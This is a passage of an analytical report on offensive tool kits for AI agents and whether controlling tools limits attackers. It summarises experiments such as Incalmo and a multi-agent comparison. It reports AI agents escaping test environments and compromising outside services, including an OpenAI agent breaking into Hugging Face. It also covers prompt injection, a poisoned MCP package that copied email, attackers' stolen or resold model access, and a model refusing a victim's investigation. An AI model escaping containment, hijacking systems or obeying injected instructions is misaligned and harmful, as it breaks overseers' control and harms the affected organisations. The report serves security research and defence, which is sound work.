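# Tool Kits for AI Agents in the Hands of Attackers, and What They Mean for Capability Control

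## What an agent's tools are and where attackers get them

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has nothing more to do. The agent does everything beyond producing text through tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call, such as a web search, a code runner or a network scanner. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, keeps memory, divides the work and carries out the tool calls. A tool kit is a harness together with the tools and written instructions for one kind of work.

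Companies build tool kits for bookkeeping, customer service and programming. Security specialists build them for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, with the owner's permission. The same software works without that permission. A kit that agents use to test or attack computer systems, with or without the owner's permission, is called an agentic offensive framework. One example is ARTEX, a public kit discussed again under internet scans.

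These kits matter for capability control, the measures that limit what an AI system, or a person using one, can do. If a model without tools can only write, keeping tools from the wrong people looks like a promising limit, but less so if those people can easily get tools elsewhere. Most of the evidence on how easily they can do so comes from cyber intrusion and may not apply to other kinds of misuse.

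### The loop, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small business asks a language model whether her web server runs outdated software. Without tools, the model has only her question and what it retained from training. It can explain why old server software is a risk, name the versions that were current when its training data ended, and tell her where to look, but it can't inspect the server. If it answers yes or no anyway, it is guessing, though the answer may read as if it had checked.

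Now the harness offers the same model two tools. One queries a server for the software version it reports, and the other looks up the latest release on the software maker's website.

1. The harness assembles a text for the model. It contains the owner's question and a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a structured call, a few lines in a fixed format that name the version checker and fill in the server's address. Nothing has happened on any network yet. The call is still only text.
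3. The harness recognises the format, checks the call against whatever rules its operator has set, and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result, a version number, to the text and runs the model again on the whole of it.
5. The model calls the second tool, and the number of the latest release comes back in the same way. With both numbers in its text, the model writes an ordinary answer containing no call, and the loop ends.

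The harness, not the model, sends calls to the server, so whoever runs the harness decides which calls go through. The business owner can set hers to require her approval before each call. An attacker running his own harness sets no such rule, so only the model or the company that hosts it can refuse.

*ATLAS* (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks involving AI, divides a tool into three parts that match these steps: the definition that the model reads (descriptions, parameter names, examples), the code that runs when the model calls the tool, and the response that goes back into the model's text. Someone who tampers with any of them can change what the agent does.

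### Five things an operator has to assemble

A working agent needs a model, a harness, tools, credentials and a computing budget. Commercial products bundle most of these into one subscription, but an attacker may have to find each one separately.

The model can be hosted, meaning it runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. It can also be open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. MITRE lists both among the things attackers obtain, along with "uncensored" variants altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and models advertised expressly for malicious use.

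The harness is ordinary software, ranging from a short program to a system that splits a job among several agents and keeps notes for them between runs. The tools are often older than language models. Network scanners, for example, have existed for decades. According to the catalogue's entry on software tools, attackers repurpose legitimate programs, which need not involve AI.

The credentials an operator needs are a key to the model service, if the model is hosted, and often a login for the systems the agent will work on. The business owner has both. An attacker starts without the login, and getting it is a large part of an intrusion.

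The budget is less obvious. In the simplest harness the model rereads the whole accumulated text at every step, so cost grows faster than the length of the task. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), then after *n* steps the model has read

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens a step and 100 steps, the final text is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 5 million. Harnesses trim old text and providers charge less for text they have already processed, so real bills grow more slowly than this. Still, a long operation against many targets costs money, which gives an attacker a reason to make somebody else pay.

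When a provider bans an attacker's account, the attacker loses the hosted model and the key to it. The attacker still has the harness and tools on disk and can use them with another account.

### MCP and skills

Moving those leftovers to another model used to take work because every combination of harness and tool needed its own connecting code. Ten harnesses and fifty tools could require up to 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each harness and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 60.

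One such standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. The trade publication CIO Dive describes it as the de facto standard for connecting models to outside data sources. A developer wraps a tool in a small program called an MCP server. The harness connects to the server, requests a list of what it offers, and passes the descriptions to the model, as in step 1 above. Calls and results travel over the same connection. The tool's developer doesn't need to know which model will use it.

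A skill is a reusable set of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to perform a task. In the web server example, an MCP server would supply the version checker, and a skill would contain instructions to check the version, look up the latest release, look up known flaws in the installed version, and report the urgent flaws first. Much of a skill is written in ordinary language, so it is as easy to copy as a document.

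In principle, then, any model can use either, though a weak one may pick the wrong tool or garble the call. Experiments are needed to show how much the model matters, but users no longer have much technical reason to stay with one provider. Tools are also plentiful, with MITRE counting thousands of publicly available MCP servers. Developers release them through code repositories, software package registries and dedicated directories. Some run remotely, so the user installs nothing. The great majority of tools serve ordinary purposes, which is part of the difficulty, because attackers can also use a scanner packaged for administrators.

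### The routes to a tool kit

Attackers can write a kit themselves, which takes programming skill and time. They can describe the parts they want and have a coding agent write and debug them. They can copy a public kit and maintain a fork, an independent copy that they can change and publish. They can buy or rent a kit from someone who built it for sale. Or they can take over another person's account or key to use a model or kit that someone else pays for.

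An attacker can combine these routes because each component can be obtained separately. For example, a copied harness, home-made instructions and a stolen key make a complete agent. Attackers can also buy access that others have stolen. MITRE's catalogue lists commercial services that resell access to AI models, partly through accounts hijacked from paying customers. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to pick out.

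Renting a finished service would require the least of the buyer. In a report that CIO Dive covered, the network equipment company Cisco predicted that criminals will offer agent services on the dark web "that can be rented to perform end-to-end hacks". Cisco reasoned that techniques state-backed groups now use will spread to ordinary criminals. Evidence from forums is a better guide than this forecast to what sellers currently have.

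### An attacker's own kit, a hijacked agent, a poisoned tool

Press reports use "attacks with AI agents" for situations that have little in common beyond the agent. The web server helps to separate them.

An attacker may run his own agent against a business's server from outside. He chooses the model and the tools, and he either pays for the runs or steals access to them. The business need not use AI at all. This report uses "tool kits in the hands of attackers" to mean this case, which concerns capability control most directly.

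In a hijacking, the attacker uses someone else's agent. He might plant an instruction on a web page that the agent will read, a trick known as prompt injection. If it works, the agent follows the instruction using its owner's tools and permissions. The attacker needs no tool kit of his own, but he gets only the tools that the owner connected. MITRE observes that agents often hold more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them attractive targets.

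In a poisoning attack, the tool itself is malicious. In one case in the Cisco report, someone published a malicious package that looked like an MCP connection to the email platform Postmark. According to CIO Dive, the package blind-copied every email that passed through the agent to an address the attacker controlled. The harmful code ran in step 3 of the loop, so the attack worked without the model misunderstanding anything. A poisoned tool definition acts earlier, in step 1. If the harness puts the descriptions of all connected tools into one text, a malicious description can steer how the agent uses a legitimate tool, even if the agent never calls the malicious one.

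The categories partly overlap. A poisoned tool is one way to hijack an agent, and an attacker who copies a stranger's public kit could install a poisoned one himself. But the remedies are quite different. Cisco advised businesses to give agents the least privilege they need and to monitor them closely. That is sensible for an owner worried about hijacking or poisoning. It doesn't restrict the tools of an attacker who runs his own harness, though it may leave him less to find once he is inside a business's systems.

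### Where MITRE's catalogue puts all this

Analysts use MITRE's catalogues as a common vocabulary for labelling incidents, so the choice of categories affects which kinds of incident can be counted. The July 2026 edition of ATLAS, one of these catalogues, has many entries on agents and their tools. The table below lists five that help distinguish an attacker's own kit from a hijacked agent and a poisoned tool. MITRE grades the maturity of each as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized.

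| Entry | What it covers | Whose agent | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain Capabilities | Finding and acquiring software for an operation | Unspecified | Realized |
| Develop Capabilities | Building such software oneself | Unspecified | Realized |
| Deploy AI Agent | Launching an agent inside the victim's environment | One the attacker launches | Realized |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Using access to an agent to call its tools | The victim's | Demonstrated |
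| Poisoned AI Agent Tool | A victim's agent calls a malicious tool | The victim's | Realized |

An attacker's own kit belongs under Obtain Capabilities or Develop Capabilities, but neither has a separate entry for it. Obtain Capabilities has three subdivisions: ready-made attacks on AI models, software tools, and generative AI. If an attacker copies an agentic offensive framework, its scanner belongs under software tools and its model under generative AI, but the harness that joins them has no obvious place. Develop Capabilities has a single subdivision, for attacks on AI models, so a home-built kit can go only under the general heading. Nobody could work out from these labels how common tool kits are, because an analyst might give the same label to an attacker who downloaded an old-fashioned scanner and to one who downloaded a system of agents that runs the scanner, interprets the output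 and decides what to try next.

MITRE's entry Deploy AI Agent comes closer. It describes an attacker who gives the agent its instructions, grants it tools and turns off requests for confirmation. MITRE adds that the attacker also gives up some control because the agent acts autonomously. But the entry covers agents launched in the victim's environment, not those that work from the attacker's own machines.

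The entry AI Agent Tool Invocation does not cover attackers' own tool kits. An attacker does have "access" to his own agent, but the rest of the definition refers to gaining greater privileges on a system and reaching tools that users cannot reach directly. The entry's former name, LLM Plugin Compromise, which appears in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), made this clearer.

This slant goes back to ATLAS's original focus on attacks against AI, reflected in its full name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. The first 14 agent-focused techniques, which MITRE added with the agent security company Zenity, all concerned the abuse of an agent, or of AI services, inside a victim's organisation. MITRE's *secure ai v2 release* (2026) lists prompt injection against organisations' chatbots as an initial scenario for the exercises MITRE has built around the catalogue.

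Defenders who look up acquisition find little to act on. D3FEND, a companion catalogue, connects attack techniques to defences through the digital objects both involve, such as files or network traffic. Its pages for MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* and *AI Agent Tool Invocation* list no such objects yet. The gap is understandable for *Obtain Capabilities*, because acquisition happens on the attacker's machines and on other people's websites, where the eventual victim has nothing to monitor.

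MITRE's older and broader catalogue, ATT&CK, covers intrusions in general. Anthropic mapped 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity onto ATT&CK and concluded in June that the framework does not fully capture the tools and activities that make AI-enabled attackers dangerous, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). On 13 October MITRE released version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes as adding both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, as well as an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Among the additions, 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, singles out prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents. Both describe what happens during an attack, after the attacker already has his tools.

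## Theory: when control of tools limits what an agent can do

Keeping tools from an attacker is worthwhile only if the attacker's agent can do much less without them. How much less depends on the attacker's other resources. A network scanner adds nothing to a model that can't interpret its output, and a stolen login is of little use to an agent whose budget runs out after five steps. The model, harness, tools, credentials and budget jointly determine what an agent can do, and how much each one contributes depends on the others.

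A safety test therefore measures a model together with the tools, harness and budget the testers gave it. Suppose a developer gives a new model a command line and a network scanner, finds that it can't break into a practice network, and releases it. Someone who then connects a better tool, or pays for ten times as many steps, has an agent that the test didn't cover.

### Better results from the same model

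Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) quantified this idea in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (programs that structure the model's work, as a harness does), ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for a short round of extra training. They compared the techniques by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which the computing power used in initial training would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute *C′* does without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

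One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took roughly 0.1% of its original training compute. In another case, a harness called LATS let GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train. LATS made up for the difference in training by running the weaker model about 80 times as much per problem.

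These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, whose authors had reason to pick flattering tests. They also warn that the measure doesn't work for agents. A bare model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require either, and the ratio is meaningless. Comparing two harnesses on the same task would make more sense, but they found little data of that kind. Their review is good evidence that tools can matter a great deal, but it gives little indication of how much a particular kit adds for an attacker. Experiments that change only the tools are better suited to measuring that.

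They still concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities with the best available enhancements, treat the results as a lower bound, and act before a model reaches the level that worries them, to leave room for later improvements. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models now sets a similar standard. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), under the Code, providers of the most capable models should test them with tools and scaffolding attached and add a safety margin for future gains in capability.

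The same reasoning applies to people who publish harnesses. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that users can often swap the model inside a penetration-testing kit, so the kit may become more capable after release without any action or control by its author. They cite cochise, a harness that Happe and Cito built, whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. The builders reported this figure themselves, and a rise that large means the success rate started at about 6% or less. Even so, cochise's early results would have been a very poor guide to its later ones.

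### A task of ten steps

Modest gains at each step of a long task can produce a sixteenfold improvement in the success rate for the whole task. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the intrusion succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the intrusion about 11% of the time. If tools raise its success rate at each step to 95%, it completes the intrusion about 60% of the time.

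Now suppose the maker withdraws those tools and the attacker finds a substitute that gives him 90% per step. He succeeds 35% of the time, which is less than with the withdrawn tools but still more than the 11% he started with. The table also covers an agent that may retry each failed step once, and a task three times as long.

| Tools | Success per step | Ten steps | Ten steps, one retry per step | Thirty steps |
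|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 11% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Substitute | 90% | 35% | 90% | 4% |
| Best | 95% | 60% | 98% | 21% |

On the ten-step task without retries, the withdrawal removes about half of what the best tools had added for the attacker. On the thirty-step task it removes about four-fifths, because small differences compound over more steps. Compounding also helps explain the cochise figure. Raising the success rate of each of ten steps from 60% to 80% multiplies the overall success rate by almost 18.

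All these percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that steps are independent. In a real intrusion they surely aren't, because some networks are easy throughout and others are hard. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99% of steps on half its targets and 61% on the other half. The average is still 80%, but the agent now completes the ten-step task 46% of the time, almost always on an easy target. Multiplying average step rates can therefore make an agent look much weaker than it is. It can also make an agent look too strong, because one that misreads an early result and builds on the mistake will do worse over a full run than tests of the separate steps suggest.

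Retries matter even more. With one retry, an 80% step becomes a 96% step, since both tries fail only 4% of the time. An attacker with basic tools and retries (66%) then does better than one with the best tools and no retries (60%). With retries, withdrawing the best tools lowers success only from 98% to 90%. This assumes that the agent notices when a step fails, that the second try doesn't fail for the same reason as the first, and that the failure doesn't alert the defenders. Happe and colleagues mention a simulated attack of 32 steps that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed. An agent that couldn't recover from errors would need to be almost 98% reliable at every step to have an even chance of completing it. So either the model's steps were very reliable or it often recovered from its mistakes. Either way, withdrawing a somewhat better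 tool would make less difference than the ten-step example suggests.

An attacker can also retry the whole attack on somebody else. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) assumes a criminal who wants as much money as possible from a large population of victims and doesn't care which of them pay. He can fail most of the time as long as attempts are cheap. If one run costs him $10, a success costs about $93 on average with the basic tools, $29 with the substitute and $17 with the best tools. Withdrawing the best tools leaves him with the substitute and raises his cost per success by about 70%. That makes the attack unprofitable only if a success is worth between $17 and $29 to him.

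An attacker who wants the files of one particular company, and who will alert it if he fails, can't spread his losses like this, so he faces the full drop from 60% to 35%. Tool controls should therefore protect a single well-watched target more than they protect the mass of small businesses. But people who go after such targets are also more likely to have the money and skill to build their own tools.

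### Four conditions

The drop from 60% to 35% applies to an attacker who actually loses the tools. Many won't. Let *a* be the share of attackers who still have the tools after the control takes effect, because they kept a copy or found one. Average success among attackers then falls by

(1 − *a*) × (success with the tools − success with the best substitute).

If 70% of them keep a copy, the fall is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 percentage points. The fall is large only if few attackers have the component to begin with and the substitutes are clearly worse. Copies must also be recallable or lose their value over time. Otherwise *a* rises again as people share them.

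Controlling access to an ordinary network scanner doesn't limit what an agent can do, because anyone can get one. A provider can cancel a stolen key to a hosted model, but another stolen key works just as well. A new harness is scarce until its author publishes it. After that, nobody can recall the copies, and it is unclear whether they lose value over time. A program that exploits one known flaw loses value as people install the fix. A harness may stop working when a model service changes its interface, but a competent user or a coding agent can often repair it. The holder of an old copy can also connect it to a newer model, which makes the copy more useful than before.

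The fourth condition is that lawful users lose less than attackers. This is hard to meet because penetration testers who respect a withdrawal stop using the tools, so for them *a* is zero. In the example, they lose the full 25 points, while attackers as a group lose 7.5. A control that treats everyone alike will tend to do the most harm to those who obey it. Verified access could exempt lawful users, but someone would then have to tell them apart from attackers.

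### The same call, with and without permission

The business owner might hire a penetration tester to check the web server. The tester's agent calls a scanner with the server's address, and an attacker's agent can make the same call, identical character for character. The tester's scan is lawful because the owner gave permission, while the attacker may be starting a crime. That permission is recorded in a contract or an email and appears nowhere in the call.

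In the narrowest form of the dual-use problem, a typical tester and a typical attacker make the same tool call equally often, so a provider can't use the call to tell which of them is the customer. A filter on that call can only stop both or help both.

A longer record contains more clues, such as the order of the calls, the number of targets and what the agent does once it gets in. But providers built many of their safeguards to judge single requests, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that these are much less effective when harm comes from a long sequence of actions that each look innocent. A user's claim to have permission is weak evidence, because he can lie. Requiring human approval of each step doesn't help when the human is the attacker. Happe and colleagues call such approval a safety measure, which lets a well-meaning operator prevent an accident, not a security measure.

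Strict safeguards can also stop the victim of an attack from getting help. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agent's hacking ability. Happe and colleagues report that Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate the break-in, but the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. An attacker who met the same refusal could have switched models just as easily.

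### Control by model providers

Gardhouse and colleagues think the companies that provide general-purpose models are in the best position to exercise control. A provider decides when to release a capability and who can use it. For some risks, building a safeguard into the model is also more efficient than asking every agent developer to build one. The four conditions support this view for the most capable hosted models. Few companies can train such a model, its parameters stay on the provider's computers unless someone steals them, and the provider can close a user's account.

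They write that providers "arguably have far greater leverage" over misuse than the people who deploy agents, but that restricted access and staged release give providers no leverage over how a customer builds the model into an agent once the customer has access. That is plainly right for open-weight models, but for hosted models it leaves out another control. The provider of a hosted model receives the whole text that the harness assembles at each step, and Davidson and colleagues had already suggested that developers analyse such traffic and stop risky uses. This analysis would show the provider much more than a single call does, though not whether the customer has permission.

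The bigger weakness is that attackers can use substitutes. Happe and colleagues write that autonomous penetration testing required hosted frontier models until recently. They cite newer research in which small models that people can run themselves achieved competitive results, though they say these models are typically less powerful than hosted ones. If the gap is like the one between success rates of 95% and 90% per step, provider control still lowers an attacker's chance of completing long tasks, but by much less if his agent recovers well from errors. Providers also have little control over tools that other people make. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the thorniest part of the problem under the EU's AI Act, because an independent tool maker counts as neither a model provider nor a system provider.

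### Building offensive agents under guard

Zhuo and colleagues start from the premise that such controls fail, since attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and even restricted models can leak. They conclude that AI-driven attacks are inevitable and that defenders should build strong offensive agents themselves, to learn how attacks will unfold before attackers do.

The plan has three parts. Developers would measure each version of an offensive agent and assign it to a release tier, which determines where and how it may run. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems where every tool call leaves a tamper-evident record. Developers would then use the offensive agents' findings to train or supervise separate defensive agents that are limited to detecting, diagnosing and repairing flaws. They would release only the defensive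 agents to the public.

Defenders do gain from capable models. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, and attributed 271 fixes in a single Firefox release to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited public access to that model, so the case supports staged release. It is weaker support for training agents to attack, because Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for cybersecurity.

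The plan depends on access controls, so the argument against them also counts against the plan. If restricted models tend to leak or others rebuild them, the same could happen to a purpose-built offensive agent, and an attacker who got a copy would be better off than if nobody had built it. Zhuo and colleagues admit that keeping such agents in the hands of responsible researchers is a significant challenge, and suggest access control at the level of the whole system as one possible solution. They answer the broader objection by arguing that attackers will develop the capability anyway. That may be true, but defenders benefit only if they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good agent.

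The ranges' isolation is a further worry. After Zhuo and colleagues published in February 2026, Happe and colleagues described agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised other organisations' services. Those environments may not have been as strict as the ranges Zhuo and colleagues have in mind, but two leading developers still failed to contain agents they were testing for this very ability. Releasing a defensive agent also carries some risk. If a test confirms a repair by triggering the original flaw, an attacker can learn from it how to trigger the flaw on systems whose owners haven't installed the repair.

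### What tool builders owe

Happe and colleagues hold that the person who uses an agent bears the main responsibility for what it foreseeably does, but they don't excuse the builders. They draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that when many separate actions combine to cause a morally significant outcome, everyone who contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. On that view, the developers and researchers who made the kit could also be responsible.

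Happe and colleagues then test this with a thought experiment. A builder gives his penetration-testing agent the best safeguards available, including limits meant to stop it from attacking systems without permission. Later a user connects a newer model, which gets around those limits. They think the builder still contributed to the harm but is difficult to blame, because he couldn't have foreseen or prevented what the model did.

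This excuse is getting weaker. A builder in 2023 might not have expected a change of model to transform his kit, but one who has read about cochise should, even if he can't predict which safeguard will fail. Happe and colleagues seem to assume this in the duties they propose for builders. They say builders should test at least two models and report which models and versions they used, so that readers can separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Builders should also keep logs and publish a review of what the harness will refuse, what it can't refuse because the model is unpredictable, and how others might modify it.

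Documentation of this kind helps careful users but does little to stop malicious ones. Happe and colleagues acknowledge that their ethics don't cover malicious hackers, and that publishing a tool's source code helps such people remove its safeguards. A builder's ethical duty could limit attackers earlier, when the builder decides whether to publish at all and may still have the only copy. Happe and colleagues argue from the principle of doing no harm that a builder should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. Applying this test means guessing what the tool will do with models that don't exist yet. They observe that researchers in this field often argue that their prototypes don't work well enough for real attacks. With a harness like cochise, that can stop being true when the next model comes out.

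## Controlled experiments: what tools add to the same model

Cochise improved because its users connected newer models. To learn what the tools contribute, an experimenter has to instead keep the model fixed, change the harness or the tools, and test both versions on the same task.

The result depends heavily on which tools the weaker version of the agent has. In every experiment below, it has some kind of harness and usually a command line, which lets it run any program on its machine. If the standard free penetration-testing programs are installed there, the agent already has much of what a human tester would use. Most of these comparisons therefore measure what a specialised kit adds to ordinary tools, which is roughly what an attacker loses if he can't get the kit.

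### From puzzles to whole networks

Researchers first tested attacking agents mostly on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver exploits a planted flaw to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. EnIGMA, a harness from 2024, gave agents interactive security tools for these puzzles. Unlike an ordinary command, which runs once and returns its output, an interactive program such as a debugger stays open for further instructions, so the harness has to keep the session alive between the model's turns.

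Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Cyber-Zero* that EnIGMA did well only with leading proprietary models. They ran the reverse experiment, keeping a faster version of the harness fixed while they trained open-weight models on 9,464 simulated puzzle-solving sessions. On 323 puzzles, with one attempt at each, training raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 22.0% to 33.4%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter programming model from zero to 16.7%.

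A puzzle usually involves one machine, but an intruder in a company network has to move from machine to machine. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) built 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines each to test whether agents could do this. The agent had to steal data in ten of the networks and gain full control of particular machines in the other 30.

The researchers first tried existing systems on ten of the networks. The best was Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with a command line and a prompt they had written with an expert at a leading model company. They then compared this baseline with the same model using Incalmo, their own kit, on all 40 networks. Each version had five trials per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. Sonnet 4 reached at least one key asset in at least one trial on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 without it. With Incalmo, it reached a key asset in all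 five trials on 28 networks, while the baseline did not do so on any. A trial cost up to $15 in model fees, and testing every combination of nine systems and ten models would have cost $270,000, so they ran only the best baseline on all 40 networks.

In the baseline, the model writes every command itself. With Incalmo, it chooses among five broad actions: scan a network, search a machine, move to another machine, gain more privileges, and copy data out. Programs that contain no language model then carry out the chosen action. Separate services record what the agent has discovered and compute which machines it could reach next, so the model can look up this information when needed.

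Singer and colleagues also read the baseline's logs to find out why it failed. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands had nothing to do with the task. It also got the details wrong in 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks. In one run, the accumulated text reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command added more than 30,000 characters, mostly file paths. The researchers suspect that the model loses track of its plan when it has so much text to process.

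A gap of 37 to 3 is far too large to be luck, but the researchers were testing their own kit on networks they had built. Anthropic, where Lucas works, acknowledged in its account of the research that some of Incalmo's tooling was made with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools. But an algorithm generated the layouts of 30 of the networks, so the builders can't have fitted the kit to each one by hand. The result is convincing for networks with the kinds of known flaws that Incalmo can exploit, though it is much weaker evidence about networks whose flaws aren't in the kit's library.

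### Taking Incalmo apart

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, in tests on ten networks. When they replaced the five broad actions with 19 narrow ones, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. The narrow actions mirrored the library behind the broad ones, so the models failed even though they had working exploits. This version may have been unfairly weak, though, because it also took away the unrestricted command line, and the command-line baseline had succeeded on two of these networks.

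Hiding the record-keeping services from the models but leaving the broad actions in place reduced performance less, by one to five networks depending on the model.

In another test, on three networks, they replaced either one or all five of the system's conventional programs with agents running Sonnet 3.5, an older model. The system failed on all three networks when all five programs were replaced, but it could still succeed when only one was, depending on which one. The older model could plan an intrusion but couldn't reliably carry out all the steps, so the programs supplied skill it lacked.

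Tools without a language model didn't work either. Caldera, an automated attack simulator from MITRE with more than 1,000 actions, failed on the ten networks and frequently attacked its own machine.

Incalmo, however, made the choice among capable models less important. With Incalmo, all ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. One network imitated the 2017 data theft from the credit agency Equifax. Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, stole all the data from every database there with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 with a command line obtained a single file. A provider that restricts its best model but sells a small one freely could therefore still supply what an attacker with a good kit needs.

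At the time, a provider could at least have cut that attacker off. Singer and colleagues also tried open-weight models but got meaningful results only from hosted ones. They had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-5 models because the company's safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks.

### More attempts with the same agent

An attacker who can't get a better kit can use more computing power with the one he has. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much this would help on a small computing budget, equivalent to eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip used to run AI models. They ran an open-weight Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters in an existing harness, on 36 test puzzles from a competition for high-school students.

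The researchers tested five ways an attacker could spend the budget: repeating the whole attempt, allowing more steps in each attempt, having the model revise its instructions after a failure, having it redesign the harness's workflow, or training it on its own successes. Training changes the model, so only the first four keep the model fixed, as this section's comparisons require. None of the five required a stronger model or outside advice. Within the budget, the researchers could raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline. For example, a 40% relative improvement would take an agent from solving half the puzzles to solving about 70%.

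Repetition has a large effect on scores, and papers count it differently. Suppose an agent runs *n* times on a puzzle and succeeds *c* times. If someone picks *k* of those runs at random, the chance that at least one is a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 3 runs out of 12 scores 25% if it gets one attempt and 84% if it gets five. It is the same agent in both cases. Singer and colleagues counted any success in five trials, which makes their baseline's 3 out of 40 look even worse, while the *Cyber-Zero* scores are for a single attempt.

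Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell when he has succeeded and can start again from the same position. Puzzles meet both conditions because the flag confirms success and the puzzle resets. So do some real tasks, such as analysing a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but not guessing passwords on a login page that locks the account after several wrong ones. For targets of that kind, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt, so the attacker has to improve his attack beforehand on a copy. This matches the theoretical point that retries help less against a single well-watched target.

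Even on puzzles the returns diminish. More steps don't help a model that keeps issuing the same failing command, for example.

### One agent or several

Many public kits divide the work among several agents. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether this helps when the tools, prompts and spending limits stay the same. The test used 20 small programs (ten web services and ten compiled programs), each with one deliberate flaw. Three models attacked every program with the agents organised in five different ways, once with the source code and once without, for 600 runs in total. A program that used no language model checked whether the agent had found the flaw and could exploit it.

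| Organisation (120 runs each) | Flaw found and confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working separately, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents voting on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| A planner directing specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Two branches, one led by a planner | 51.7% | $0.155 |

In the winning design, three copies of the single agent work separately and the harness keeps the best result, so the attacker is buying two more attempts. The table implies that a run cost about 9 cents with three agents and 3 cents with one. Although the spending limits were equal, the experiment doesn't show that three agents beat one agent that spends as much as they do.

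The extra attempts also helped less than independent attempts would have. If the single agent had a 50.8% chance on every program and its attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, so the copies mostly failed on the same programs. Still, each additional confirmed flaw cost less than 50 cents, a negligible amount for an attacker.

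Adding structure to a harness can make it worse. The planner did worse than a single agent because it acted only on its first guess, and the run ended if that guess was wrong.

The choice of model mattered less here than how the agents were organised. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 all scored between 47.5% and 52.0%. Model and organisation both mattered less than the target and what the agents knew about it. Agents confirmed 67.0% of the flaws when they had the source code and 32.7% when they did not. They confirmed 74.3% of the flaws in web services and 25.3% of those in compiled programs. Three agents outperformed one by 20 percentage points without the source code (95% confidence interval 8 to 33) and by about 7 with it (0 to 15).

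David and Gervais had built a multi-agent hacking system themselves, so they had little reason to favour the single agent that came out cheapest. The main weakness of their study is that its targets are so small. The longest has 44 lines of code, while real software can have millions. The experiment cost $40.88 in model fees, so others could afford to repeat it on larger programs.

### A Windows network in October 2026

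Incalmo's models are now old, and newer ones might need a kit less. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested current models on a public practice network of five Windows servers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions, and an intruder who controls it controls most of the network. The agents started with an ordinary employee's login, as if an attacker had already stolen one.

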